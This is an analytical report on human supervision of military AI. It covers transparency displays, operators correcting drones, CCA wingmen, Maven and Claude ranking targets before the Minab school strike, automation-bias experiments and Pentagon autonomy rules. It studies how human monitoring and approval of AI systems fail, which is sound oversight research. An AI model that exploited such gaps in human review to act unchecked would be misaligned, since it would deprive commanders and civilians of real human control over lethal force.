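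Participants completed eight scenarios seeing only the agent's plan, eight seeing its reasoning as well, and eight also seeing its predictions and their uncertainty. Both misuse and disuse were lower when participants saw the reasoning, with or without the predictions. Trust ratings were higher when they saw the plan, reasoning and predictions together. The extra information did not slow their responses or increase their workload.

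In a second experiment, Stowers and colleagues tested uncertainty separately from prediction. One display showed the plan and reasoning, another added predictions, and a third added both predictions and uncertainty. Showing uncertainty improved decisions overall, most clearly correct rejections, with a similar trend in correct acceptances. Barnes and colleagues do not report response times for this experiment, so the better decisions may have taken longer.

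This time trust ratings did not rise significantly, so a designer who judged the displays by those ratings would have missed their benefit. Participants had improved mainly at recognising when not to follow the agent. That is probably better for safety than a general rise in trust, since a display that raises trust in bad plans as much as in good ones makes misuse more likely.

### How far transparency can help

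The IMPACT participants had two advantages that the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked. The agent was wrong in three of eight cases, so they had frequent reminders to check it. They also received alerts with evidence for one plan or the other. A crew that sees one wrong label in several thousand tracks, and has nothing to compare it to, would probably gain much less from a better explanation.

Experiments with small robots that accompany an infantry squad gave less consistent results. In one, displaying a robot's reasoning raised people's trust, but adding predictions and uncertainty did not raise it further. In a follow-up, predictions improved trust and situation awareness, while uncertainty again made no difference. Barnes and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out where displaying uncertainty helps. It may help most when a person can choose between plans, as in IMPACT,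 and less when a robot has to react before anyone can compare them.

More information can also do harm. In the laboratory's convoy simulations, where an agent suggested route changes, short explanations reduced misuse, but unnecessary detail worsened performance. Explanations also take time to read. In the earlier fan-out example, adding 10 seconds of reading to each interaction would cut the number of robots one operator can handle from seven to five. Participants in the first IMPACT experiment did not slow down, but they made one decision at a time.

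The reason displayed for a plan may also differ from what actually produced it. Operators cannot see IMPACT's internal processing, so they compare its plans by results such as fuel use and time to target. This comparison helps them choose between plans, but it would not reveal that the software had overlooked a friendly boat unless the boat affected one of the displayed figures.

### Correcting drones that defend an airport

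Participants in the IMPACT experiments judged plans, whereas those in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) stepped in while trained agents were at work. Five simulated drones had to stop one hostile drone before it reached an airport's restricted zone. The researchers trained the five drones by reinforcement learning, giving the team a point for stopping the intruder and taking one away if it got through.

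The participants first directed all five drones themselves for 30 to 40 runs by placing waypoints on a map. In a second round they watched trained agents fly the drones and intervened when they thought it necessary. The researchers then used recordings of successful runs to train new agents.

In the harder of two scenarios, people stopped the intruder in 64% of runs when they controlled everything. Drones following hand-written rules stopped it in 53%, and trained agents in about 80%. New agents that learned partly from 500 corrected runs passed 80% after 1,000 training runs, while agents without examples needed 5,000 or more. Islam and colleagues think the corrected runs were such good training material because they covered more of the airspace than runs by people or agents alone.

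People reported much less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when correcting the drones than when controlling everything. However, they always controlled everything first, so practice may explain some of the difference. As in the OFFSET trials, low workload could also mean that people had stopped watching.

The study didn't measure trust, but its success rates illustrate a difficulty in supervising capable machines. On average, the participants were worse at the task than the agents they were correcting, so overriding the agents at random would probably have lowered the success rate. Their corrections could help only if they recognised when the agents were about to fail.

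Islam and colleagues argue that people contribute context, for example when a system mistakes a routine police patrol at the airport's edge for an intruder. Their simulation could not test this because it contained only one drone, which was always hostile, and nothing that could be mistaken for it. They also assumed perfect communications.

### Students in simulators and soldiers under fire

Few participants in these studies resembled the soldiers who would use such systems. Those in the four-drone study were 24 years old on average, and more than half had no experience with drones. The researchers do not describe any of them as soldiers. For the airport study, Islam and colleagues advertised to computing students at the University of Alberta and to industry partners. Thirty people consented but only 11 finished, and 80% had no background in flying drones or defence. Barnes and colleagues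 do not describe the participants in their summary of the IMPACT experiments.

Experienced participants are hard to recruit in large numbers. Barnes and colleagues describe a simulation in which nine people with combat experience in the Israeli army directed a surveillance drone, but a human operator played the part of the software.

Students and soldiers probably share the basic limits on attention that make four video feeds hard to watch. Soldiers, like students, are also likely to miss more wrong labels when a display hides them in a separate tab. The studies are therefore reasonable evidence for choosing one display over another.

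Short laboratory missions are much weaker evidence of how often soldiers would miss an error. In the four-drone study, the software made four mistakes in five minutes. A soldier may see a machine work well for weeks before it fails, and so has much more reason to stop checking. The Patriot crews had also been trained to trust the software. For both reasons, short laboratory missions probably understate complacency.

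Danger could make operators rely on machines more or less. A soldier may check a warning more carefully because a mistake could kill someone, or act on it at once because waiting could kill her. Students face neither risk, so their behaviour can't show which effect would be stronger.

### How far the Air Force's drone wingmen have come

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered "loyal wingman" drones. A fighter pilot directing them will have to decide how much to rely on each one while flying at high speed, possibly with an enemy nearby.

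The programme has two aircraft in production, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) dates the YFQ-42A's first flight to August 2025 and the production contracts for both aircraft to June 2026. The YFQ-44A first flew after the YFQ-42A, by the end of October 2025. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reported then that Anduril was emphasising the aircraft's semi-autonomous piloting. A further candidate from Northrop Grumman has since flown (Rogoway, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*).

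Both production designs have now fired an air-to-air missile at a "digital target" over the Mojave Desert. The YFQ-44A did so in July 2026, after tests in a simulated setting of whether its data link carried out an operator's commands accurately (Bennet (2026), in *Air Force Fires AIM-120 From YFQ-44A in Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program Milestone*). The YFQ-42A followed in November (Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Such launches can show that the aircraft releases a missile properly, but they give a pilot little practice in judging whether to believe a drone's report about a real aircraft.

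Other tests have involved people more directly. In a July exercise, the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit flew YFQ-44As alongside crewed aircraft and practised refuelling and rearming them, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). In October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions in flight, and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres (ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*). That flight paired one pilot with one drone, so it could not test how a pilot divides trust among several.

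At the start of December 2026, two drones of each type flew to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large-force exercise. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, also report an Air Force general's warning that pilots controlling such drones risk being overwhelmed by data. UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida* quotes an officer from the experimental unit who had confirmed in September that nobody had yet tried the drones in a large-force exercise. The Air Force wants at least 500 of the drones by 2032.

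Research on training may not keep up with that schedule. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a National Academies timetable that put research on training people to calibrate their expectations of autonomous teammates six to ten years away. Counted from the academies' 2022 report, that is 2028 to 2032.

### A manual for surprising behaviour

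Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, thinks the service needs written guidance much sooner. His War on the Rocks article *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of these aircraft, in autumn 2025. The software had to hold an altitude and speed inside a marked area and choose which way to turn to stay there. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered the aircraft onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision.

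Search was right to step in, but he argues that the same instinct will later lead to disuse, in the sense used above. Operators normally treat unexpected behaviour as a fault, but software that finds its own solutions may surprise them by doing something useful. If they override everything they don't understand, the Air Force will have paid for autonomy that nobody uses.

He proposes an "agent manual" for the job of supervising such software on any aircraft. It would have three main features:

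- It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software. Software trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt to a different mission more easily than to the same mission in an area of another shape.
- It would state risk as a probability. Simulators would produce a map of how reliably the software performs each task under different conditions.
- It would count the operator's attention as part of the difficulty. A task becomes harder if it needs frequent commands and the pilot can give one only every five minutes.

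Search rejects three alternatives. He thinks that senior leaders should not dictate how units use the drones, that advice to "expect the unexpected" is too vague, and that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is the wrong place for such detail.

Rating how difficult a task is for the software is sensible, because people readily assume that tasks they find easy will also be easy for a machine. Turning inside a box is simple for any pilot, yet the software got it wrong. Including the operator's attention also fits the OFFSET trials, in which overload depended on events as well as on the number of robots.

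A manual might state that the software turns correctly 95% of the time, but an operator surprised by a turn needs to know how often surprising turns are correct. Suppose the software makes 950 correct turns and 50 wrong ones, and a competent operator is surprised by 4% of the correct turns and 80% of the wrong ones. He would be surprised by 38 correct turns and 40 wrong ones, so only 49% of the surprising turns would be correct. If he relied on the manual's 95%, he would trust the software far too much when it surprised him.

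He also has to weigh the consequences. If *p* is the chance that a surprising turn is good, letting it continue makes sense only if

*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × harm

*p* has to exceed 50% when the possible harm equals the benefit, and 99.9% when the harm is a collision, say 1,000 times worse than the benefit of a clever turn. Search's decision to intervene would be correct at almost any realistic value of *p*. A manual could change what pilots do mainly where a mistake would do little harm, such as when a drone cuts a corner of its patrol area over empty desert.

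Supporting an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free runs, so estimating the probabilities for 20 tasks under ten sets of conditions would take about 600,000. That many runs would be feasible in a simulator but not in flight tests, so the estimates would depend on how closely the simulator resembles combat. Search acknowledges that sensor data may be worse in a live mission, and warns that software with ten thousand years of perfect training data would still fail if its latest update contained a bug.

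His proposal also leaves out the pilot's display. If the aircraft had shown its intended turn a few seconds in advance, which is the first level of the SAT model, Search could have rejected the turn before it began. Pilots would probably benefit from both a manual, which can only give a drone's average record, and a display that shows what a particular drone is about to do.

Pilots in combat won't have time to look anything up. Search expects instructors to teach the manual's contents until the right response becomes instinctive. That works for a machine whose behaviour stays the same, but a software update can change how a machine behaves overnight, and pilots would then have to unlearn instincts that were correct the day before.

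## Software that proposes targets faster than people can check them

The US military now prepares targets with software that works much faster than its staff can. Staff who review proposed targets in a headquarters may see only what a database holds about a building hundreds of miles away, whereas a pilot directing a drone wingman can at least see it turn the wrong way. In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and on the same day it hit an elementary school.

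### From sensor data to a commander's approval

The software is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds under a $1.3 billion contract. It is named after Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon effort to identify objects in imagery. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface. It then classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, ranks the targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. A commander decides whether to attack.

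The drafted justification probably saves lawyers time, but it is a weak check on the proposal because both use the same data. If a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, the justification will contain the same error.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that before 2026 a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. They add that in the Iran war the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

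Unlike a weapon that selects its own target, as Russia's V2U drone reportedly does, a missile launched from a Maven plan flies to coordinates that a person approved beforehand. The commander is therefore in the loop for the attack, but may have much less influence on which targets reach the screen and in what order. A V2U errs when it misjudges what is in front of its camera, but an error in a target list can date from years before the war.

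Maven can also misidentify objects in images. According to Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, it identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Bloomberg published those figures in 2024, so they are a poor guide to the current software. They also do not measure the problem at Minab, where the building was easy to see but the record of its use was wrong.

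### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The building had been inside the base until a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated them. The New York Times (2026) found that satellite images showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school also had a website.

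The US Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, still labelled the school building as military when it passed the data to Central Command (CENTCOM), according to people briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

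Officials may have had another chance to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

In September, officials described the Pentagon's internal investigation to Bloomberg. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they blamed faulty intelligence, old imagery, heavy dependence on AI and cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians. They also said that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets.

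The Pentagon has published none of this. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said independent findings had reached CENTCOM in April, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. In October, people familiar with the matter said senior officials meant to hold the report until after the November elections, while officially the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). There was still no official explanation of the causes on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which drew on The Atlantic.

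A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd.

The best-supported death toll is 156 or 157. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and 95 wounded. Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156 in April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the prosecutor's breakdown: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a teacher. Bloomberg puts the number of children at 123. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, but Military Times gives 168 as the minimum for everyone killed, so 168 may be an early total that was mistaken for the number of children.

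### What AI contributed

No published evidence shows that AI selected the school as a target or misidentified it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, but other accounts of Bloomberg's reporting do not include this claim. Even if Maven did recommend the site, it may only have repeated the Defense Intelligence Agency's label.

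On the first day, Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates, according to Military Times, and Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets, according to The Decoder. Neither figure shows how many of the targets struck came from the software, or whether the software suggested the school.

There is also good reason to think that people chose the site. Former military leaders told Semafor (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that the IRGC complex would have been a "deliberate" target, which planners select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. They said that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. However, they were describing the usual process rather than anything they had seen in this case.

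Investigators reportedly made a narrower criticism of AI. Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, these staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

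This is hard to reconcile with the warnings CNN's sources described. If the target-development platform was already flagging old intelligence, the staff had the alert they were supposedly waiting for. The platform may be separate from Maven, in which case an officer working in Maven might never have seen the warnings, but this is unclear from the published accounts. Better software would help prevent a repeat if staff received no warning, but would do little if they dismissed one.

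Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that an image and the first intelligence are only the start of checking a target, and that working from outdated imagery was common. "Humans, not AI" is therefore a fair explanation of where the wrong label came from. It explains the whole failure less well, because the people who checked the target seem to have assumed that software was doing the checking and so done less of it themselves.

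According to one of Bloomberg's sources, Palantir has since built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed.

### How much time each target gets

On 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified at a hearing on military AI and human rights held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes her as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." In her view, the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software's recommendation. She cited Ukraine, where AI has cut the time some decisions take from hours to minutes.

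The military does not appear to have replied publicly to the testimony. Earlier in the year, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, had said that AI helped staff work through vast amounts of information while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Mysyshyn questioned whether people can use this authority, though she did not dispute that they have it.

Part of the answer is arithmetic:

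time per target = reviewers × working minutes / proposed targets

Nobody has published how many people reviewed targets for the Iran war, so the table below uses the 20 and 2,000 people from the earlier targeting cells. The 1,000 targets are from the war's first day. The 12-hour shifts and the two weeks of preparation are invented.

| Reviewers | Working time | Targets | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
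| 20, one for each target | One 12-hour shift | 1,000 | 14 minutes |
| 20, two for each target | One 12-hour shift | 1,000 | 7 minutes for each reviewer |
| 20, one for each target | 14 shifts | 1,000 | 3 hours 22 minutes |
| 2,000, one for each target | One 12-hour shift | 1,000 | 24 hours of work, shared among reviewers |

Fourteen minutes might be enough to compare a recent image with the record, but probably not to order a new image, search for a website and ask the agency that supplied the data how old it is. The review time in the first row is also an overestimate, because the 20 people in the Army's cell did all the targeting work, not only the final review.

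The third row is the military's best defence. If planners chose most of the targets before the war, they did not have to check them all on the day of the strikes, and a rate of 1,000 strikes a day is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on each. But the Washington Post, as relayed by Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, reported that the military had added hundreds of locations to the list in the weeks before the attack. If it added 500, the three hours and 22 minutes would fall to two hours and 14 minutes.

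Reviewers don't have to spend the same time on every target. If 20 people give 900 targets five minutes each, they have 99 minutes left for each of the other 100. This works only if the mistaken targets are among those 100. Reviewers could choose them quickly by the age of the intelligence, and the school would easily have been included. If CNN's sources are right, warnings had already identified such targets, and officials decided not to spend the time checking them.

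More time alone would not have been enough. A reviewer who spent an hour in the main database would still have found the military label, because the analyst's note was in another system. The patrol leader in the opening example had the same problem when her tablet displayed only the words "armed man".

### Experiments on following wrong advice

Even a reviewer with enough time and good information may defer to the software. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary.

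Participants practised five times with feedback, then judged ten more pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, a "team member", described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and participants could keep their own answer or change it.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this. Participants who got every practice picture wrong switched to the AI's answer more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

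Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The switching rate is therefore a better measure of reliance than of automation bias. The participants were members of the public, who may behave differently from people trained to identify targets.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues addressed both points by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey and counted how often each group abandoned a correct answer because the AI gave a wrong one.

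| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of trials where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the relevant one for a safeguard, since approval is meant to catch wrong proposals. The third row probably overstates how strongly both groups distrusted AI. The paper describes its trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it counts 516, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 44% with AI advice ≈ 519). The count therefore seems to include many trials in which the cadet was already right and had nothing to change.

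The cadets' result is encouraging but, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets volunteered, were better at the task from the start, and took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Reviewers who followed wrong advice as often as the cadets did would approve one or two of the 20, and reviewers who followed it as often as the public did would approve three or four. By that measure, human approval is a valuable safeguard, although a single wrong approval can still lead to an attack on a school.

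Reviewing Maven's proposals is harder than the participants' task in the experiment. The participants answered before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer starts from the proposal. They could check the advice against a picture, but at Minab the record was wrong. The advice they received was also often wrong, as in the IMPACT experiments, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate.

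The experiment also tested only one form of automation bias, in which a person follows bad advice. In the other form, a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues could not measure this second form, which is the one the officials described at CENTCOM. A low rate of following wrong advice therefore offers little reassurance about Minab. The experiment's design suggests one inexpensive remedy, which would be to show reviewers a recent image and have them record what they think the building is before they see the software's label.

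### Approval or monitoring

The Pentagon's plans would reduce the human role further. In April 2026 it approved an unannounced revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures US forces use to decide what to attack. Bloomberg News, which reviewed the document, reports that it calls current practice "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. A new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

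The doctrine also warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, notes serious moral and legal dilemmas, and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them, though a presidential memorandum has ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons.

When Bloomberg asked about the revision in June, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes the future, but then "always" applies only to current practice. The official did not define "critical operational decisions", which surely include approving a strike but may not include deciding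 which sites go on the list or whether anyone checks how old their records are.

Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could prevent mistakes like the one at Minab. Software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a person. The argument is strong because the school had a website and software can check 1,000 targets without fatigue. The doctrine also expects AI to corroborate intelligence by comparing data from several platforms. But if those platforms all draw on one outdated database, their agreement would confirm as little as the agreement between the two Patriot batteries did in 2003.

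None of these uses requires AI to initiate an attack, and letting it do so while people monitor creates a separate risk that unchecked targets will be struck. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 20 reviewers can check 480 targets in a 12-hour shift, which leaves 520 of 1,000 proposed targets unchecked. Those 520 wait if each strike needs a person's considered approval, but if AI initiates strikes and people monitor, they all go ahead unless somebody objects in time.

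## The rules on human judgment in Washington and Geneva

A weapon that starts an attack by itself while people monitor it would fall under a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, although some news reports have said it does. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, told reporters, including those at Breaking Defense (2023), that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

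### One drone with a marked target and one that searches

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose its targets and attack them by itself after somebody has switched it on. Some of these weapons are "operator-supervised", so an operator can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

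If the patrol leader marks a truck on her tablet and orders a drone to attack it, the drone is semi-autonomous because she selected the target, even though it steers itself and follows the truck if the radio link fails. Another drone, which she tells to search a square kilometre and attack any military truck it finds, is autonomous because its software selects the target.

| Her order | Can she stop the attack? | Category | Extra approval by senior officials |
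|---|---|---|---|
| Attack this truck | Not if the link fails | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| Attack the four trucks in this convoy | Not if the link fails | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| Attack any military truck in this area, while she watches | Yes | Operator-supervised autonomous | Needed |
| Attack any military truck in this area, with no radio link | No | Autonomous | Needed |
| Shoot down drones attacking the base, while she watches | Yes | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not needed |

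A weapon's category depends on who selects the target, not on whether anybody can stop the attack. A drone that its operator cannot call back may therefore need less approval than one the operator can watch and stop. This is defensible if the operator looked at the target ten seconds before the drone hit it, but less so if the drone has a long way to fly.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a harder example. A brigade launches a swarm at a formation of tanks that a scout aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. According to the article, it is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks. If they did, they would probably no longer be semi-autonomous. A tank driving at 30 kilometres per hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of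 about 314 square kilometres. Unless something had tracked each tank, the drones could recognise only the type, and under the directive a type of tank is not a specific target group.

The category also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones could carry out a whole attack by themselves, but operators reportedly make the final decision. A change of settings could turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon. Under the directive, a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the senior approval, and commanders may not use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one, or modify it to be one, without that approval, unless an exemption applies.

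### Judgment before launch

Developers must design both of the leader's drones so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment that applies in every context. The primer adds that judgment means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control.

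On that reading, the leader can exercise her judgment over the searching drone before launch, when she chooses the area, the time and the kind of target. She may never see the truck it destroys. Judgment before launch may well be enough in a stretch of desert that holds only enemy vehicles, but it is hard to defend in a village where a farmer might drive an old army truck.

In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the directive maintains that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text contains no such rule, and its definition of an autonomous weapon describes one that operates without a human in the loop. The official may have meant current practice. Just Security says it knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon that picks its own targets, but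 also of no direct Pentagon denial.

### Testing, time limits and displays

The rules on testing are more concrete. Developers must test both categories of weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". If they later change a weapon, they must test it again to make sure that its critical safety features haven't been weakened. This is sensible, since an update can easily change how a machine behaves. However, the rules apply to individual weapon systems, and the directive does not explicitly require testing different companies' machines together, which is how two Navy drone boats were operating when they collided in 2025.

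The directive sets no maximum error rate either. Developers have to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and an under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Stricter thresholds require much more testing, since a limit of one wrong attack in 1,000 takes about ten times as many error-free tests to support as one in 100.

Weapons in both categories must also complete an attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and the operator. A drone that cannot do so must break off or get further input from the operator. The searching drone therefore needs the leader's permission to follow a truck out of its square kilometre, and it must break off if jamming prevents contact with her. She or her commander decides how wide the limits are, so even an approval that lasted ten hours would satisfy the wording if one of them had intended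 it.

One rule requires an operator's screen to show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. This might have helped in the F/A-18 case of 2003, when the tactical director who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" apparently did not realise that they would then fire without another order. It would have been less help to the crew that shot down the Tornado, who understood well enough what their weapon was doing but lacked evidence about the aircraft.

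### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Among other things, they check that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the separate testing rules.

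Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the extra review. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones are also exempt, provided they attack equipment and not people. This second exemption is reasonable because an incoming missile may leave no time to ask for permission, but it also seems to cover Patriot's automatic mode. A weapon like the one that killed three allied airmen could therefore still be exempt from the review.

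The exemption for the defence of drones could cover more than it appears to. If the patrol leader's scout drones came under fire and an armed drone attacked the enemy gun truck by itself while she watched, the attack would probably count as defence of the scouts, even if the patrol had sent them deep into enemy territory.

The directive does not apply to unarmed machines or to systems that are not weapons. It does not cover a scouting drone whose software mislabels a man with a broom as armed, even if someone orders an attack because of the label. It probably does not cover Maven either, because Maven proposes targets and leaves the attack to other systems. Just Security warns that autonomy may come to depend more on networks of connected machines than on any one weapon, which would make rules written for individual weapon systems harder to apply.

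Outsiders cannot judge how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report to Congress which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons, and notice of any waiver.

### The order to rewrite the directive

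On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is meant to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The memorandum does not specify which parts of the directive to keep. It requires military AI to be reliable and controllable but does not use the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which describes a person on the loop.

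The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear from published accounts whether the Pentagon issued a new directive, so any changes cannot be described reliably. The defense secretary must notify the defense committees in Congress of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. If the Pentagon met its deadline, the committees should have known by early October.

The administration justifies faster fielding mainly by pointing to competition. According to the memorandum, earlier governments slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while rivals deployed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated in six months and had to account for what adversaries were about to introduce. The Congressional Research Service says autonomous weapons could work where communications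 fail. It also cites the argument, from a March 2018 US paper, that automated identification and targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

The argument about communications is a good one, but the directive already requires no senior review for a drone that guides itself to a target a person has picked. Loosening that review would mainly speed up weapons that choose their own targets, and there is much less evidence that they choose well. It is also hard to tell whether the review has delayed anything. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

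The senator in that headline is Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat who fought in the Marine Corps. In a letter of 12 June to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI targeting recommendations. He also asked how the Pentagon would stop an enemy from manipulating a weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians. The United States could lose its bases in an ally's territory after such an attack, which would give an enemy a reason to provoke one.

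Gallego's other questions concerned civilians in host countries, briefings for allies, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter. He was right to ask about more than fully autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon can also kill friendly troops if the person who picks the target relies on a wrong label, and neither the weapon nor the software that supplied the label would have gone through the senior review.

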